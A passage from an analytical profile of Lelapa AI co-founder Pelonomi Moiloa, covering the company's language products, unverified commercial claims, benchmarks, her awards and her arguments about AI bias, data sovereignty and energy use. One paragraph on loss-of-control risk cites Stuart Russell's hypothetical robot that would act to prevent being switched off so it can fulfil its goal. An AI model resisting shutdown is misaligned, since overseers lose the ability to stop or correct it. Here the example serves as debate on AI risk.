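By March 2026 Lelapa AI offered eight languages. isiZulu was the strongest, and Moiloa described Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, West African French, Sesotho, Afrikaans and South African English as first versions. Her list did not include isiXhosa or Setswana, although in 2023 she had named both as part of the plan for reaching most South Africans. About a quarter of the population speaks one of the two at home. She had also mentioned text-to-speech before the 2023 launch, but in September 2026 it worked in three languages and was not yet part of the product line.

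Moiloa says some of the continent's biggest companies have contacted Lelapa AI, but that doesn't show they bought anything. The company's sales page displays a dozen names under the heading "The World's Top Companies Trust Lelapa". Among them, Mozilla and Atlantica Ventures are investors, Masakhane and the RAIL lab are the founders' research groups, and Microsoft gave computing credits. The bank FNB and the phone company Vodacom look more like customers, though the page doesn't list what they buy. Lelapa AI appears not to have published any revenue, customer numbers or funding since its first round.

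Its performance claims are also hard to check. Moiloa calls the isiZulu models "world-class" and says nothing will beat them. On its sales page, the company says Vulavula "Beats Big Tech" in an enterprise case study, but doesn't name the competitors or give scores. Moiloa also told Mzekandaba that the company's translation models need 60% less data and 60% less computing than usual to add a language. These may be the same saving, since training the same model on 60% less text takes about 60% less computing. The $300 billion market estimate is also the company's own.

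No independent test of Vulavula seems to be public, but some of its rivals have been tested. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice software, published isiZulu word error rates on a standard speech test. Google's Gemini Flash 2 had a rate of 27.5%, ElevenLabs' own Scribe 34.6% and OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 93.4%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are probably better. Moiloa said in September 2026 that general models had improved on some local languages, those for which their developers had enough data.

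More recent evidence favours her small-model approach. *The WAXAL ASR Benchmark* (2026) compared speech models on conversations in 19 African languages. The best large model, used without further training, had an average word error rate of 64.9%. Fine-tuned models between 3 and 40 times smaller averaged 38.0%. But the tuned models are open source, so the result also helps anyone who wants to compete with Lelapa AI. The company could settle much of the question by letting outsiders test Vulavula and the latest general models on the same code-switched calls. Benchmarks such as Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*, which covers 53 models and 61 African languages, already make similar comparisons.

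Lelapa AI also has local competitors. Botlhale AI analyses multilingual calls too, and its co-founder Thapelo Nthite said in TechCabal's *Botlhale AI bets big on South Africa's multilingual call centres* (2025) that up to 70% of call-centre conversations are not in English. Lelapa AI puts the share of calls in African languages at 40–50%. Both companies benefit from a high figure, but even the lower one implies a large market. In Cape Town, Untapped AI (2026) builds its own voice models and claims a distribution network that reaches more than 25,000 businesses, with investment from a major phone company. Those businesses aren't necessarily paying customers, but such a network could matter more than a somewhat better model. Moiloa also seems to think the models themselves matter less. She told Mzekandaba that the value lies in where companies use them, and that many still don't know how to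 use them to raise revenue or cut costs.

She plans to build models that handle isiZulu first, because it combines complicated words with constant code-switching, and then expand to other languages, including some outside Africa. She thinks small models that need little data would suit the majority world, her term for Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. The methods may well transfer, since Turkish, like isiZulu, builds long words from many smaller parts. Local knowledge won't transfer as easily, and in Asia or Latin America Lelapa AI would be the kind of outsider its founders warned about.

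## What has she been recognised for, and what has she said publicly about AI?

Moiloa received most of her awards in 2023 and 2024, when Lelapa AI was new and outsiders had little of its work to judge. She began arguing publicly about AI earlier, in a talk she gave while at Nedbank, and has maintained ever since that the people who build and own AI are responsible for the harm it does. Her evidence varies in quality, and some of her figures are wrong.

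### From a newspaper list to TIME

In 2019 the Mail & Guardian, a South African weekly, put her on its annual list of 200 young South Africans. The paper received about 6,000 nominations that year, according to its *200 Young South Africans 2019* (2019). Staff drew up a shortlist for each category, and writers interviewed the people chosen.

It is unclear why the paper picked her. She isn't in the science and technology section, where one would expect a data scientist, and there were ten other sections, including civil society and education. Lelapa AI mentions the award straight after her scholarship trust and coding academy, so the award may have been for community work. It was probably not for her work at Nedbank, because nominations opened at the start of the year and she joined the bank in April.

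TIME included Moiloa in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published on 7 September 2023, seven months after Lelapa AI's launch. She appears under "Innovators" in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), with a profile by Anna Gordon. Jacobs explained in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) that TIME's journalists spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources and cut hundreds of nominations to 100. They looked for industry leaders, people outside the big companies working on ethical questions, and people trying to use AI on social problems.

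She says she was also one of the faces on the cover. TIME (2023) said in its announcement that the cover showed 28 of the 100, but it named only a few of them. Her claim therefore rests on her word, though she is unlikely to be mistaken about it.

Moiloa mistook the invitation for spam. She told Sulaiman that she ignored the first email and still had doubts during the interview because the interviewer yawned throughout. She has mixed feelings about the listing because "we also hadn't done so much at that point." Her assessment is fair, since in September 2023 Vulavula was at best in beta and InkubaLM was almost a year away, so TIME was recognising a promising plan.

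The attention also made her nervous. She says a start-up is supposed to be free to fail, but that Lelapa AI has less room to do so because people see it as representing Africa.

The Skoll Foundation lists two more awards, Bloomberg Catalyst in 2023 and Mozilla's Rise 25 in 2024, and calls her a TED speaker. Mozilla's investment arm had invested in Lelapa AI in 2023, so the Rise 25 award is weaker evidence of what disinterested outsiders thought of her.

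A second Lelapa AI founder, Benjamin Rosman, made TIME's list in 2025, as Ndlovu reported in *Wits professor named in Time's 100 most influential people in AI list* (2025). TIME wrote that he was tired of being asked about the "African angle" on AI, which is central to most of Moiloa's public arguments.

### How prejudice gets into a machine

She made the earliest of these arguments in *Protecting Machines from Us*, a 70-minute online seminar on 23 September 2020, which the organisers listed under the misspelt name "Moila". In her abstract, she wrote that the greatest threat from machine learning is software that doesn't reflect the diversity of its users. She described human society as "inherently biased and loaded with prejudice" and argued that people pass this on to the machines they make. She wanted engineers to study the problem as thoroughly as they study the design of neural networks.

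This can happen in at least two ways. One is through the decisions a model learns from. Suppose a bank trains a model on its staff's past loan decisions. If the staff turned away reliable applicants from one suburb, the model will learn to do the same. Deleting race from the data won't help much in South Africa, because apartheid laws determined where people could live, and an address is still a good clue to race.

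The other is through gaps in the data. Suppose 90% of the photographs used to build and test a face detector show light-skinned people, and it misses 1% of their faces but 20% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which looks low. More photographs of dark-skinned people would probably fix the detector, whereas more loan decisions by the same staff would only train the first model to copy them more exactly.

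Moiloa reused the title in 2023 for an April podcast, Hanselman's *Protecting Machines from Us with Lelapa AI's Pelonomi Moiloa* (2023), and for a talk. Looking back in 2026, she said "I was one of those ethics people" and added that people are now much more careful about bias than they were then.

### Why she thinks technical fixes fall short

Moiloa (2022), in *Hindering the Expansion of Problematic AI*, took the argument further. She published the essay on Lelapa AI's blog on 19 December 2022, two months before the company's launch. In it she describes three stages at which experts try to prevent harm:

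1. When they define the problem, they can ask whether it is an ethical one to solve and whether they are measuring the right thing.
2. When they develop the system, they can make its workings less secretive.
3. When they release it, they can control who gets the data and the model, and follow good practice and regulation.

She considers these steps important but insufficient, because every machine operates within what she calls "the hegemony", meaning the existing structure of power. For example, a lender might use software to decide which debtors to pursue first. Even if the lender measured debts accurately, published the code and obeyed every regulation, the software would still serve the lender, and the debtors would have had no say in its purpose. Moiloa proposes designing AI around the people it could harm, and for purposes beyond profit.

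That is a good argument about who gets to set the goals. She supports it with a weaker one, that AI comes out of a history of war and modern statistics out of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Moiloa got several details of this history wrong in *Protecting machines from us*, a 2023 talk for Germany's Goethe-Institut. She said that DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name, but the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and DARPA did not exist until 1958. She also said that Alan Turing developed the ENIAC computer and that it broke the Enigma code. ENIAC was an American machine for calculating artillery tables, and Turing's codebreaking machine was the Bombe.

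The talk's transcript was generated automatically, so some of the errors may not be hers. Her general claim about war is more accurate than the details, since the US Army paid for ENIAC and military money supported much early AI research. She is also partly right about statistics. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the measurement of correlation, both promoted eugenics. But other basic methods came from astronomers calculating the orbits of planets and comets. A method's origin also doesn't determine what people can do with it now, and Lelapa AI trains its own models with the same statistics.

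The company also doesn't fit the essay's standard well, because its main customers are businesses that want to make more money from their callers. The Esethu licence comes closer to meeting it, because its fees go back into African-language data.

### Data as a raw material

In August 2023 Moiloa told Reuters that outsiders could take Africa's data "in the same way material resources were taken from us", then process it and sell it back. She said they could also use it against Africans, for example in AI-driven misinformation campaigns. Her concern is part of a wider argument about data sovereignty, the principle that a people or country should control how others store, use and sell data about it.

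The comparison with mining is only partly apt, because a company that copies recordings of isiZulu speech leaves the originals in place. But the speakers lose their bargaining power, since a foreign company that already has the recordings has no reason to pay for them. Its product may also undercut anything a local firm could build. Returning the data would therefore achieve little, and what matters is the terms on which people hand it over.

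Moiloa warned that a rush to build translation tools could leave speakers worse off, referring to a debate in New Zealand over software for the Māori language. She applied the same concern to her own company, telling Reuters that Lelapa AI had to work out how to protect "the communities from whom we are extracting information" and how to pay them fairly. Lelapa AI gave its first concrete answer, Esethu, in 2025.

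### Sentient AI as a privileged worry

By the time of the Goethe-Institut talk, ChatGPT had set off a public argument about whether machines might become conscious and take over. Moiloa said this worry "comes from quite a privileged position" and that she had little patience for it, though she was glad other people were thinking about it. She said "climate change will get us first", either directly or through the unrest that would follow as people fled, and that other things already frightened her more.

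Besides the loss of African researchers to rich foreign labs, she described:

- systems that discriminate by accident, such as exam-monitoring software that worked badly on darker faces, so that students who hadn't cheated faced accusations;
- systems that people build to do harm, including surveillance tools and apps that remove women's clothes from photographs;
- financial obstacles, such as a funder that took over a year to pay Masakhane a grant and insisted that an outside contractor monitor the spending, "almost as if they're children";
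- African start-ups that have to register abroad to attract investors, which takes their income and intellectual property off the continent.

Funders often want independent checks before paying a loosely organised network, so using the contractor may have been routine. A year's delay is harder to defend, particularly when the group was already publishing research.

She also argued that blaming AI lets people avoid responsibility: "It has no will. It has no intent." She said that people decide who matters and the machine copies them.

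Researchers who worry about losing control of AI would reply that the danger doesn't depend on sentience. The chess computer she mentions in the same talk beat the world champion without feeling anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot would plan to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement, which Jacobs quotes, putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

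Calling a worry privileged also does not show that it is mistaken. People with secure jobs and reliable electricity have more time to think about distant dangers, but if AI did escape human control, people in poor countries would be no safer than anyone else. The order in which dangers arrive is also a poor guide to which ones deserve attention, because some need it long before they do visible damage. Climate change is one of these, and it is already doing serious harm in Africa. Moiloa suggested that it might kill everyone, but mainstream climate science does not expect that.

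Her point about responsibility still holds. A company that chose an algorithm can use "the algorithm decided" as a convenient excuse, and people who fear loss of control also blame the developers who take the risk.

In 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time, Moiloa said that AI "at this stage" could not make decisions for itself. That description fits less well now that developers run models as agents that carry out long tasks and choose many of the steps themselves. In March 2026 she still explained the premise of the talks in much the same way, saying that machines have no will at this stage.

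### What she would copy from the majority world

In her Goethe-Institut talk, Moiloa said technologists in the majority world have learned to prefer specific systems to general ones, because systems built for English speakers elsewhere so often fail in Africa. She said they also tend to build tools for practical problems, while the film industry has taught everyone else to want machines that resemble people. She would rather use computers for what humans can't do.

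Moiloa rightly objects to taking a model that learned from one population and using it on a very different one. But her statement that "Specificity is better than generalization" is too strong as a rule for machine learning, because a transcription model that couldn't generalise would understand only the callers in its training recordings.

She also admires collective work, and gave the example of a Masakhane paper with more than 50 authors from over 24 African countries, which the group had to fight to get published. When someone asked how the network did so much without funding, one member replied that its funding was ubuntu, the idea that people depend on one another and have obligations to one another. The answer is attractive but hard to square with her complaint about the late grant, since a group can write a paper on goodwill but needs money to rent computers.

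### The energy used to train ChatGPT

Moiloa contrasted this frugal approach with ChatGPT, saying its training had used enough electricity to supply 12,000 South African households for a month. South Africa was having severe power cuts at the time. Her figures resemble a well-known estimate for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which David Patterson and colleagues published in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021).

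| | Moiloa's talk | Patterson and colleagues, for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 522 tonnes | 552 tonnes |
| Electricity | 12,000 MWh | 1,287 MWh |
| Households supplied for a month, at 1,000 kWh each | 12,000 | 1,287 |

The transcript has "megawatts", which measure power, but her calculation only works in megawatt-hours. The two carbon figures differ by two swapped digits, which could be the transcription software's mistake. The electricity figure is about nine times too high. Her division is correct (12,000 MWh is 12 million kWh, and each household uses 1,000 kWh), so the error was in her starting figure.

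Her figures of 522 tonnes emitted to generate 12,000 MWh work out at about 44 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would require an exceptionally clean grid. The published figures give 429 grams, which is normal for a grid that burns a lot of coal and gas.

Even the correct number doesn't support her claim that the technology "is not sustainable". Developers train a model once for all its users. Divided among 100 million people, 1,287 MWh is about 13 watt-hours each, roughly one phone charge. Her case would have been stronger if her figures had included the electricity needed to run these models every day and to train much larger ones.

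### A "desperate optimist"

In 2026 Moiloa agreed with Sulaiman that she was an optimist, then corrected herself to "a desperate optimist". She is optimistic because she thinks it would be miserable to live without believing that one's work could improve things, which is a reason to keep working but doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

She was already hopeful about AI in 2022, when she wrote of a "successful human-machine hybrid future", and she ended the 2023 talk on a similar note. She now talks more about what AI could provide. She argues that people often excuse inequality by saying there isn't enough to go round, and that AI could bring services to many more people at lower cost. She would particularly like software that privately interprets information about a person's body, so that patients and their doctors understand what is going on.

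Her conditions are that the benefits don't go only to an elite who can pay, that a few companies rich enough to run very large systems don't take control of the technology, and that more people have a say in what gets built. Lower costs alone won't meet these conditions. By the reasoning of her 2022 essay, whoever owns the AI could keep the savings.
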